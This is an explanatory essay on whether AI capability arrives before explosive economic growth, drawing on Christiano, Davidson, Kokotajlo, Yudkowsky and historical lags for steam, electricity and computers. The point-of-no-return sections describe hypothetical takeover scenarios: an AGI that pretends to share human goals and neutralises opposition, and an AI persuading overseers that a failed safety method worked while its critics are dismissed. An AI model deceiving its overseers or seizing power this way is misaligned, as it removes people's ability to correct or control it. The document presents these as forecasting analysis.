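AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence on AI forecasts, checked a general version of the rule against the historical record. It looked for times when world output doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found exceptions only between 4000 and 3000 BCE and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE. The industrial revolution was gradual enough to follow the rule. This mildly supports Christiano, because the exceptions come from the period with the worst data. But they also fall in the era when farming spread, and that is one of only two known switches between growth modes, so it makes up a large share of the relevant history.

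Christiano's main argument is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody will probably build AI that is merely very powerful before anyone builds AI that is incredibly powerful. The weaker version would already be worth a great deal. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier another company could have spent half as much on an AI that would transform the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime.

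Christiano applies the same reasoning to research. As AI systems get better at improving AI, they should eventually contribute about as much as human researchers do. He estimates that AI would then take something like a year to become twice as useful. He sees no reason why AI should overtake people only once it can double its ability in ten seconds, since it would already have overtaken them when the two were improving AI equally fast.

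A gradual takeoff can still come with very little warning in the growth figures. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a slower-growing part driven by everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest grows at 3%. World growth is still only 3.4% in the third year and 5.6% in the sixth, but it reaches 12% in the eighth and 30% in the tenth. The AI part grows at a constant rate throughout the decade, yet most of the rise in world growth comes in the last four years.

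This example still counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, because output doubles between about year six and year ten, and annual growth never quite reaches 100%. To fall outside the definition, the AI part would have to more than triple every year, doubling in less than about seven months. This threshold doesn't depend on how small the AI part is at the start.

The example leaves out any help that AI gives to the rest of the economy. If AI made other workers much more productive, growth would rise earlier. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes this complementarity as a crux and gives Amdahl's law as a reason to doubt it. Under this rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process saves little time if the other parts take up most of it.

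### Davidson's model of partial automation

In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson modelled how AI could affect growth and research before AGI. The model measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could "readily" automate, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. Takeoff is the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of these tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

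Capability in the model depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Three things raise it:

effective compute in the largest training run = quality of software × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that AGI would take 10³⁶ calculations to train with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to perform 20% of tasks would take 10³². The gap is a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. Much depends on this guess, and there is little evidence for it. Davidson looked at how much language models improved as they grew and how intelligence varies with brain size in animals and people, and the results differ by several orders of magnitude.

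As training runs grow, AI takes over more tasks, including some in the design of chips and algorithms, which speeds up progress in both. Automation also raises GWP, which leaves more money for the next training run. With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff would last about twelve years if progress came only from human investment, and automation cuts this to about five. When Davidson varied all the uncertain inputs in a simulation, the median takeoff lasted about three years. A tenth of the simulated takeoffs lasted less than ten months, and another tenth lasted more than twelve years.

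The model implies large effects on output well before AGI. If AI automates a share x of all tasks, GWP rises by a factor of at least

1 / (1 − x)

because people can move to the tasks that remain. With half the tasks automated, twice as many people work on each remaining task, and output doubles. Firms can also run many more AI workers than there were human ones, which raises output further until the tasks that still need people hold it back. Davidson's guess for that limit is the cube of the first factor. Automating 20% of tasks therefore raises GWP by between 25% and 95%, and automating half of them multiplies it by between two and eight.

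Suppose AI went from performing almost no tasks to performing 20% of them over five years. By this formula, automation would add 5 to 14 percentage points to growth in each of those years. World growth would be visibly abnormal before takeoff began by Davidson's definition and years before AGI, which is the best case for growth coming first.

The model in the Open Philanthropy report assumes that firms use the AI as soon as it can do the work, and the report lists this missing delay between development and deployment among the model's limitations. Faster growth would appear before AGI only if the deployment lag is shorter than the takeoff. If takeoff takes three years and firms need five to adopt a new system, for example, AGI will exist before the 20% systems have had their full effect.

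Davidson guesses that actual use of AI would take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, provided the AI is aligned. If use began spreading at once and at a steady pace, firms would be using AI for fewer than half of all cognitive tasks when AGI arrived three years later. Growth would already be unusual, but most of the increase in output would come later.

AI could take over nearly all the work that determines its own rate of progress with almost no direct effect on gross world product, because that work is such a small part of the economy. In 2021 Christiano put world spending on research into computer hardware at about $100 billion a year and on AI research at about $10 billion. Together that is about 0.1% of a world economy of $100 trillion.

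### The point of no return

Whether AGI or faster growth comes first matters less to someone who plans around the point of no return, as Kokotajlo recommends. This is the point when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. It could be the day an AI that doesn't share human goals starts to use advanced weapons, but Kokotajlo thinks it would probably come much earlier, perhaps when someone deploys the system or finishes training it. It could also be a long period in which people gradually lose influence over the future.

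Some set of AI abilities would lead to a point of no return after some delay, and some possibly different set would accelerate growth after some delay. The two events would happen together only if both sets of abilities arrived at about the same time and the delays were about equally long, and there is no obvious reason to expect either. Kokotajlo therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who uses growth as a stand-in for the point of no return. He thinks there is a good chance that the point of no return comes years before growth accelerates, but says it could also come years afterwards.

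Several of his scenarios depend on it being easier to gain power than to expand production. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. To automate much of the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to become the power behind a political faction. Accelerating the economy may also require new products, new factories and competition with established firms, which could take years. Wars can be quicker, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

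In another scenario, an AI might only need to keep the people who worry about it from being heard, without taking over anything. If the method used to make it safe has failed, the AI needs to persuade those in charge that the method worked and that the critics are paranoid, as plenty of respected people would presumably be saying already. Kokotajlo adds that a company or government that dismisses the risks could use much weaker AI to win the same argument.

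Powerful AI could also arrive before faster growth if there were a cold war between superpowers. Governments might keep their best systems for themselves, so AI good enough to accelerate the world economy would exist but not be for sale. Another possibility is that research moves faster than deployment. By the time a system good enough to raise growth had spread through the economy, researchers might have produced a series of better ones, and at least one of those might lead to a point of no return very quickly.

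A long list of scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen, but one could write an equally long list in which growth accelerates first. Davidson gives about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity will exist before AI adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy. He gives three reasons for not putting the chance higher. First, adding $3 trillion would require automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, while he expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of them before it could disempower humanity. Second, people will try hard to make money from AI and to prevent it from taking over. Third, he considered AGI difficult to develop and unlikely by 2030, by which time AI might already be adding the $3 trillion. Kokotajlo's point of no return can come well before an AI can disempower anyone, so his odds could reasonably be higher than Davidson's. But Davidson's reasons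 apply to some extent to any loss of control that requires a very capable system.

### European conquest before industrial growth

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The industrial revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and Kokotajlo puts the clear acceleration of GWP around 1850. In 1000 CE nobody could have known which part of the world would dominate the rest, but by 1700 people elsewhere could do little to prevent European dominance.

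Growth was already rising, which weakens the example. Estimates in the Maddison dataset imply that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. World population growth roughly doubled between the same periods, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. European conquest and faster growth therefore began at around the same time, though someone watching world output in 1700 would have struggled to notice the change.

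This still supports the limited claim that a decisive shift in power can happen while growth is rising but far below its later peak. Christiano has compared slow takeoff to the industrial revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster, and Kokotajlo points out that the equivalent of the colonial conquests should then come early. Kokotajlo also warns against relying on the analogy, since it is unclear what in the history of colonialism would correspond to a failure of AI alignment.

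### Two stories in which takeoff and growth come apart

Kokotajlo also objects to defining the speed of takeoff by growth. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, smaller AI failures have given warning, AI systems are varied, many people are worried, progress is spread across many projects, and the world is already changing in strange ways. Two stories show how this definition can differ from Christiano's.

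In the first scenario, takeoff is slow but growth jumps. New technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect GWP. By the time someone builds an AGI that only pretends to share human goals, profitable AI products have already alarmed everyone, there have been plenty of warnings, and many groups have advanced systems. The AGI needs much less time to neutralise its opposition than the earlier inventions need to spread, and research speeds up enormously soon afterwards. World growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between.

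In the second story, powerful AI comes before faster growth. A government takes over the country's main computing centres, works with a leading technology company, and produces a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AGI is clever enough to neutralise its opposition, so people soon pass the point of no return. But it is far too expensive to replace many workers. If the cost halved every year, it would take between seven and eight years to fall to $50 an hour. The owners also need to acquire more computers and get around restrictions on the system. World output therefore doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This makes it a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though people passed the point of no return quickly and while growth rates were still ordinary.

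Both stories are invented, and the second relies on a rather convenient combination of a very persuasive AI and a very high price. Still, they show that the size of the growth jump and the amount of warning are separate questions.

One objection to Kokotajlo's whole argument is that every measure is an imperfect guide to the point of no return, and GWP is at least concrete. Kokotajlo would rather have an imprecise definition of the right thing than a definition of something else, and he thinks better measures are available. Another objection is that large economic uses of AI should come before the point of no return, so the value of AI companies could serve as the warning sign. He largely accepts this. Share prices can respond to expected profits long before output changes.

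The third and most serious objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so one would expect economic growth to accelerate at least somewhat first. Kokotajlo replies that this acceleration might require AI to automate roughly 30% of human tasks, and that AI that could do this could probably also cause a point of no return.

But Davidson's formula suggests that the acceleration would show up much sooner. Automating an extra 30% of tasks over five years would add at least 7 percentage points to annual growth. Even an extra 2% of tasks a year would raise world growth from 3% to about 5%, which would already be remarkable. Kokotajlo's reply therefore works better for explosive growth than for the first clear rise. His claim that nothing unusual will show up in GWP first depends on the deployment lag.

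### Ordinary growth until the end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, goes further than Kokotajlo. In the 2021 debate, he says growth will most likely stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, without world output first doubling over four years. He allows that output might technically double within a year if one counts an AI converting the solar system to its own purposes.

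Part of the reason is that a small improvement in a technology can greatly change what it does. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last and keeps growing if it is 1.001 times as large. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but less than a tenth of the effect on the world. An AI with 95% of the necessary ideas might therefore have very little economic effect, and the next version might be able to improve itself without human help.

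The other part is about regulation. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designs one in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination, which depends mostly on trials, approval and manufacturing. Governments could greatly raise output by allowing more migration and housing, but they choose not to. Yudkowsky expects the same restrictions to keep AI from building houses. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* concludes that very strong AI tools could exist for some time without making everybody rich, and suggests looking for other measures of their effect. For comparison, it asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists.

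Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build technology, so a sudden jump in that ability is unsurprising. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. Neither argument settles how AI development will go, because both depend on a single example that differs from AI in important ways.

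Christiano and Yudkowsky come closest to agreement on what would happen if people didn't use the technology. Christiano accepts that a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day become willing. Their dispute about growth is therefore partly about institutions. Christiano also expects trillions of dollars of investment in AI before the end of the process, with companies spending hundreds of billions on automating AI research. Yudkowsky doubts that this would raise output much beyond the spending itself. An extra trillion dollars is only about 1% of GWP, so an investment boom on that scale could happen without explosive growth.

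Events since 2021 have not settled the question. Christiano predicted that gradually better coding assistants would speed up programming well before any takeover, and they have. World growth has stayed near 3%, as Yudkowsky expects, but Christiano's view allows for that too, because the first visible effect on GWP could still be a few years away.

The disagreement affects what ordinary growth implies about when TAI will arrive. Kokotajlo reports a common inference that someone who gives a 50% chance of TAI by 2032 should give close to a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025. World growth did not reach 8%. Anyone who accepted the inference should now give lower odds of TAI by 2032, while someone who agrees with Kokotajlo or Yudkowsky has little reason to change their odds.

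In the table, the lag runs from the date the AI first exists to the year growth reaches 30%. A positive lag means the AI comes first.

| Order of events | Who describes it | Sign of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Capable AI exists, then spreads, then growth explodes | Kokotajlo, on the cause of faster growth | Positive |
| Partial automation makes growth explode before AGI | Christiano; Davidson's model if firms adopt AI at once | Negative for AGI, zero or positive for TAI |
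| Another technology makes growth explode and AGI follows | Erdil's reverse case | Negative for AGI |
| The point of no return passes before growth accelerates | Kokotajlo | Usually positive, but too late to plan around |
| Growth stays ordinary until AI ends the human economy | Yudkowsky | None, because the growth date never comes |

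## How long earlier technologies took to raise growth

If capable AI comes before faster growth, its date is the growth date minus the deployment lag. Most estimates of that lag draw on steam, electricity and computers, which economists call general-purpose technologies because each had many uses and kept improving for decades. The time between such an invention and faster growth consists of the wait for a product worth buying, the wait for wide use, and the wait for a visible change in growth. The deployment lag for AI starts only when systems that could cause explosive growth exist, so it excludes much of the time in the historical totals.

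### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Mines already used steam engines, but Watt's burned less than half as much coal for the same power. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) reports that steam still took until 1830 to match water as a source of power in Britain. At that time, steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital.

Crafts estimates steam's effect on growth by adding the contribution from giving each worker more steam power to the contribution from making that power cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Steam engines accounted for about 2.2% of national income, and multiplying the two figures gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. Over the same period, the real cost of one horsepower for a year fell from £7.9 to £4.0. Across 9.7 million horsepower, this saved about £38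 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which adds another 0.05 points a year over the forty years. Crafts then does a similar calculation for railways, which ran on steam.

Steam in all its forms added 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1800 and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution rose to 0.20 points in 1830–50, peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70 and then fell to 0.21. Railways accounted for about two thirds of the peak. Crafts puts the lag between Watt's invention and the peak at about 80 years, while the published version, Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts it at about a hundred. Both figures fit the peak period, which began 81 years after Watt's 1769 patent and ended 101 years after it.

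The delay was mainly due to the high cost of early steam power. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and water was often cheaper. High-pressure engines used far less coal but needed better boilers, and textile mills could not use them profitably until the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. By 1870 the annual cost of a horsepower had fallen to £8.

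Most of the eighty years therefore went into improving the engine. Watt's original design could not have produced the growth of the 1850s, no matter how many mills had bought it. The peak effect came within about 10 to 30 years of high-pressure engines becoming practical for mills. That interval is the better comparison for AI, because the capability date is also the date when a good enough version first exists.

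### Electricity

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983). Reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. In 1900, steam engines still supplied about 80% of the power that drove factory machinery in the United States. Electricity overtook steam by 1920 and supplied 78% of this power in 1929.

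In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running. The first factories to adopt electricity mostly replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Devine describes a Connecticut textile mill in 1895 where one motor drove 1,200 looms. This saved some energy and let the mill use power from a distant river, but it didn't change how people worked.

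The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Factories could be lighter, single-storey buildings, and workers could alter one department without stopping the others. The economic historian Paul David, whom *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, blames owners' delay in switching largely on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants".

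The gains were large when they came. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) examines manufacturers' output relative to their inputs of labour and capital. This measure grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause. Over the decade, the measure rose 76% in manufacturing but only about 22%, or 2% a year, across the whole private economy.

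Electric motors were one of several causes. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and real hourly wages in industry after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Electricity also became much cheaper after about 1914, as regional utilities built large power stations, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new factories. David and Wright think these changes reinforced one another. The forty-year lag therefore depended partly on when the war and the immigration laws happened to come, and another technology might take less time even if it requires as much rebuilding.

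### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Crafts's paper, US labour productivity grew by only 1.36% a year in 1974–90, then by 1.54% in 1991–95 and 2.43% in 1996–2001.

Computers, software and communications equipment account for all of that last rise. Their contribution grew by 0.92 points a year, from 0.87 to 1.79, slightly more than productivity growth itself rose. But they had already contributed 0.68 points a year between 1974 and 1990, which was half of all productivity growth in that period and more than steam ever contributed. (Differences in how prices are measured explain some of the gap with steam, but not all of it.) The effect was hard to see because the rest of the economy was doing badly. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*,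 had also found that computers made a relatively large contribution before 1995, and suggested that the real puzzle is why people expected so much of them.

In 1990 David compared computers with electricity. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a digest of David's argument, the microprocessor was about twenty years old in 1990, just as the electric lamp and the first power stations were in 1900. A forty-year lag like electricity's would have put the gains from computers at around 2010. They came in 1996, after about 26 years, so David was right to expect them, but the date implied by the analogy was too late.

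The table splits each case into the three intervals. For steam and electricity, wide use means supplying roughly half or more of mechanical power. For computers, it is based on a literal reading of Solow's "everywhere", so those dates are rougher.

| Technology | Invention to useful product | Product to wide use | Wide use to visible growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, if Watt's engine is the product | A few years | About 60 years, to 1830 | Up to 20 years, with the peak 20 to 40 years on |
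| Steam, if the high-pressure mill engine is the product | Just over 70 years, to the early 1840s | At most 30 years, to 1870 | None |
| Electricity in US factories | About 6 years, from the lamp of 1879 to the motors of 1885 | About 34 years, to 1919 | None |
| Computers in the US | About 3 years, from the microprocessor to the personal computer | About 14 years, to 1987 | About 9 years, to 1996 |

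None of these technologies came close to raising growth tenfold. Steam at its peak added 0.38 percentage points a year, and computers raised US productivity growth by about one point. World growth would have to rise by 27 points to reach 30%. The historical lags therefore measure the time to much smaller changes, and growth of 30% might take longer after the first clear effect. This partly offsets the correction for counting from a capable product.

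### Whether the lags have shortened

Three cases are too few to show a trend. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. It defines an adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country. Few countries recorded when they adopted a technology, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from how use grew afterwards. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then more slowly, so a curve that is still steep suggests a recent start. For steam and motor ships, the method dates adoption to 1813 in the United States, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, and to 1901 in Japan.

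Technologies reached countries an average of 47 years after they were invented, and the median lag was 35 years. (The average is 45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010), *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*.) The lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it started long before the internet.

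Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the method to 31 technologies. They find average lags of 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. The lags shrink by about 1.1% for each later year of invention:

expected lag = exp(4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820))

For a technology invented in 2025, the formula gives about 8 years. A separate fit for inventions since 1990 gives little more than one year, but it is based on three generations of mobile networks.

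Some of this acceleration comes from the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, when the product already existed, but they date solar power from the first silicon cell at Bell Labs in 1954 and electric cars from a prototype in 1973. The average lags for solar power and electric cars are 56 and 37 years. The mobile network data also count everyone living within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. Lags have almost certainly shortened, particularly for digital products, but new technologies that need expensive equipment can still take decades.

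Adoption lags also differ from the deployment lag in a growth forecast. They can end long before a technology affects total output, and the average lag includes many poor countries that adopted late. Fink and colleagues find that once a technology arrives, developing economies use it about half as intensively as rich ones. So even with an eight-year adoption lag, faster world growth could take much longer.

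### Barnett's argument for later dates

In 2021 Matthew Barnett argued that forecasters expected transformative AI too soon. One reason was deployment lag, the decades that most technologies take to go from first development to a large effect. He added that people probably overestimated how general current AI was, as researchers in the 1950s had with chess programs, and that regulation would cause delays. Even on some of the more optimistic assumptions in Cotra's forecast, he expected these effects to add a few decades.

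Deployment lag delays the wide use of AI, not its development, so it doesn't affect a forecast of the capability date, which is the date used in Cotra's definition of TAI. One argument for forecasting the date of wide use instead is that it matters more for decisions, because people can still intervene until the technology has a wide effect. That argument fails if the point of no return comes before wide use, as it does in several of Kokotajlo's scenarios.

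Another reply was that the same reasoning would apply to smartphones, reusable rockets or almost anything else, and that nothing in it justifies a figure of 50 years in particular. Someone who made the same argument in 1981 would have predicted transformative AI in 2031, which was only ten years away in 2021. Barnett answered that he was pointing out considerations that existing forecasts had missed, and that other evidence could still outweigh them. His answer supports a later date but doesn't justify the 50-year figure. Critics who accepted that deployment and regulation take time were willing to add about five years.

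Barnett later moved to shorter timelines. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts his median date for US growth above 5% at 2035 to 2040, with widely used AGI presumably causing that growth. Erdil's median in the same discussion was 2055 to 2060.

Barnett started from a forecast of AI and added the lag to estimate when the economic effect would come, whereas converting a growth curve into a date for transformative AI means subtracting the lag from the growth date. If slow adoption turns out to be the rule, that would mean a later growth explosion or an earlier date for transformative AI, depending on which of the two dates we already know.

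### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made a fuller case for slow diffusion in 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Narayanan writes in the accompanying slides that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

They divide progress into four stages, described in *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that both of them checked in draft. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to make full use of them. Later stages also produce knowledge that the earlier ones need. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, surpassed every human at chess after three hours of training, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers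 had to learn from real roads. Similarly, AI can acquire much of the knowledge it would need at work only by being used, because that knowledge is secret or unwritten.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI has spread unusually fast. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years, but most of them rarely used it, and trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer. They expect people to keep specifying and supervising AI's work, partly because badly controlled systems would make too many mistakes to be profitable.

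Some of the case is already out of date. In 2025 they judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Software is easier to check automatically than most work, though, so this is weak evidence about hospitals or construction. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the reasoning itself, arguing that gradual early effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, since a technology that can do everything a person can do might later depart from their pattern.

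If AI has to learn from use, subtracting a single lag is harder to justify. Developers would need to deploy each generation of systems in the economy before they could build the next. By the time a transformative system existed, firms would have spent years reorganising around its predecessors, so the remaining lag might be short. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could therefore be a reason to expect a later capability date more than a longer lag after it.

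### Where AI differs from motors and engines

An electric motor needed a factory to make it, a wire to power it and often a new building to be used well, whereas AI reaches offices over existing networks. AI can also do some of its own installation, such as writing the software that connects it to a firm's records or redesigning a procedure around its abilities. One reply to Barnett compared a full AGI to a highly skilled immigrant, who can find work in weeks without employers having to learn a new technology. The comparison is fair for AGI, but less capable systems will probably come first and need more help.

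The effect this shortcut could have depends on how much work people do through a computer. Americans teleworked for an average of 5.8 days a month in 2020, or about 29% of working days. If AI took over all of that work, and the work was of average value, Davidson's formula for automation implies that output would rise by at least 41%. To produce 30% growth from this source alone, AI would have to take over all of that work within about 18 months, and growth would fall back afterwards unless AI took over other work too. Running many more AI workers than the number of people they replaced would raise these figures.

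Adoption in physical work is closer to the pattern of earlier technologies. Robots, power stations and laboratories take time to build, and owners of working equipment have the same reason to wait as factory owners did in 1900. *Big tech transitions are slow (with implications for AI)* adds that early versions of a technology suit only some uses and that whole systems may need redesigning around it. But new firms can avoid much of this delay, because a company that starts with AI has no old procedures to replace. The gains of the 1920s also came largely from new plants.

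The delays caused by regulation and liability may not get any shorter. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, makes the same point about drug approval that Yudkowsky made about vaccines. Firms may also refuse to let an AI system make decisions they could be sued for until it has a long record of safe use. Cowen notes that electricity took up to forty years and expects AI to spread faster, but guesses that it will add only half a percentage point to annual growth, which is close to what steam added at its peak and far below a growth explosion.

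Competition could weaken these barriers if companies or countries with looser rules took business from the rest. But Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress* argues that faster deployment provokes more economic and social friction, which then slows AI development as well. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger. AI seems likely to spread through office work much faster at first than electrification spread, but the historical cases remain a reasonable guide to how long it takes to build things and change laws.

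### Subtracting the historical lags from 2043

In Davidson's simulations of Roodman's model, the median year in which growth reaches 30% a year is 2043. With a deployment lag of 10 years, and ignoring any measurement lag, capable systems would first exist in 2033. With a lag of 40 years, as for electricity, they would have first existed in 2003.

That second date is already past, and no AI system of 2003 could have caused explosive growth. The 26-year lag for computers would put the capability date in 2017, which is almost as implausible. If no such system existed by the end of 2026, the 2043 growth date requires a lag of about 17 years or less. That is consistent with the faster end of the range for steam after the high-pressure engine, but it is shorter than the full lag for any of the three technologies.

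Someone who still finds a 40-year lag convincing should give up 2043 as the growth date, because growth could not reach 30% before 2067 if capable systems first appear in 2027 or later. Davidson got a median not far from that, about 2075, by starting the curve from the recent growth of the world economy. Subtracting 40 years from 2075 gives a capability date of 2035, and subtracting 10 years from 2043 gives 2033. Two people could therefore expect transformative AI at almost the same time but the growth explosion three decades apart.

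## What growth models say about the delay after AI arrives

Steam, electricity and computers each took over some kinds of work and left people to do the rest, so their lags may be a poor guide to AI that can do nearly everything. To estimate the delay with a growth model, an economist instead assumes how much work machines can do in each year, then uses equations for production, investment and research to calculate output over time.

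### Why automation can make growth explode

In an economy with a fixed workforce, each added machine raises output by less than the one before, because there are fewer workers to run each machine. Doubling the number of machines therefore less than doubles output, and growth from investment alone eventually stops.

If AI can replace workers, the economy can expand its labour force by building chips and robots. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, and the extra output funds more machines. Investment alone can then sustain growth indefinitely, but only at a constant rate. Growth accelerates if some of the output also funds research, because new ideas make every machine more productive and the larger output funds more research. Davidson says the same feedback loop, with people in place of machines, broke around 1880.

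Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reduce the fully automated economy to one line:

Y = B × K

K is the stock of capital, which now includes all the AI and robots, and B is the output per unit of capital. Investment raises K and research raises B. Output pays for both investment and research, so the growth rate keeps rising, much as it does in Roodman's model.

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti list earlier work in which automating production and research together can cause explosive growth. This work includes a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, scenarios published in 2024 by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 2025 work by the research group Epoch AI, whose GATE model links AI development to the wider economy. Jones and Tonetti accept the mechanism but doubt that it will work quickly, because the feedback loop is complete only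 when machines can do every essential task.

### Weak links

Weak links are tasks that production cannot do without. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) gives the standard example, the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold and would have done so even with better engines.

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, meaning that no amount of the others can replace it.

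Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of certain tasks, which today earn a share s of national income. Those tasks stop limiting anything, and GDP then depends entirely on the rest. It rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 1. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would then raise GDP by about 2%. Unlimited output from tasks that account for half of all income would double GDP once. Spread over a decade, that doubling would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, which would then fall back. Lifting world growth from 3% to 30% this way would require the whole doubling to happen in about three years.

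The results depend heavily on σ:

| Share of income from tasks that become unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times GDP | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (half of all labour) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |

At σ = 1, the gain would be infinite, even for software. Conversable Economist reports Jones's calculation that GDP would rise by only 19% if AI replaced half of all inputs. That figure matches the formula with σ at 0.2. With σ at 0.5, the same AI would double GDP, so much of the case for modest effects depends on the value of σ.

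The evidence for a low σ is fairly good, but indirect. Economists have often estimated how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti cite one review that puts this elasticity at about 0.3 and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these values as upper limits on σ, because the estimates also reflect firms moving whole tasks from people to machines. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen.

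But the fall in computers' share describes machines that did a limited set of jobs, so it doesn't show how the economy would respond to a machine that could move on to the next bottleneck. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between groups of occupations also range from below 1 to above it, as Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. They use 0.5, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Charles Jones is an author of both papers.

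The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out what displaced workers produce in new jobs. Suppose AI takes over half of all labour, worth a third of GDP, and everyone it displaces moves into the remaining human work, doubling the labour available there. With σ at 0.3, GDP rises by about 48%, compared with 19% if those people stayed idle. The 48% is probably too high, because it assumes that displaced workers are as productive in their new jobs as the people already doing them.

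Even a 48% gain equals only a year and a half of growth at 30% a year. If σ is this low, AI that can do all cognitive work might not qualify as transformative through its direct effect on production alone. It would also have to greatly speed up research or lead to machines that can do the physical work.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

To project automation forward, Jones and Tonetti first had to measure its past pace, which no official statistics record. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. They call this step a "heroic measurement." By the tool's estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 2% of the tasks that people still did.

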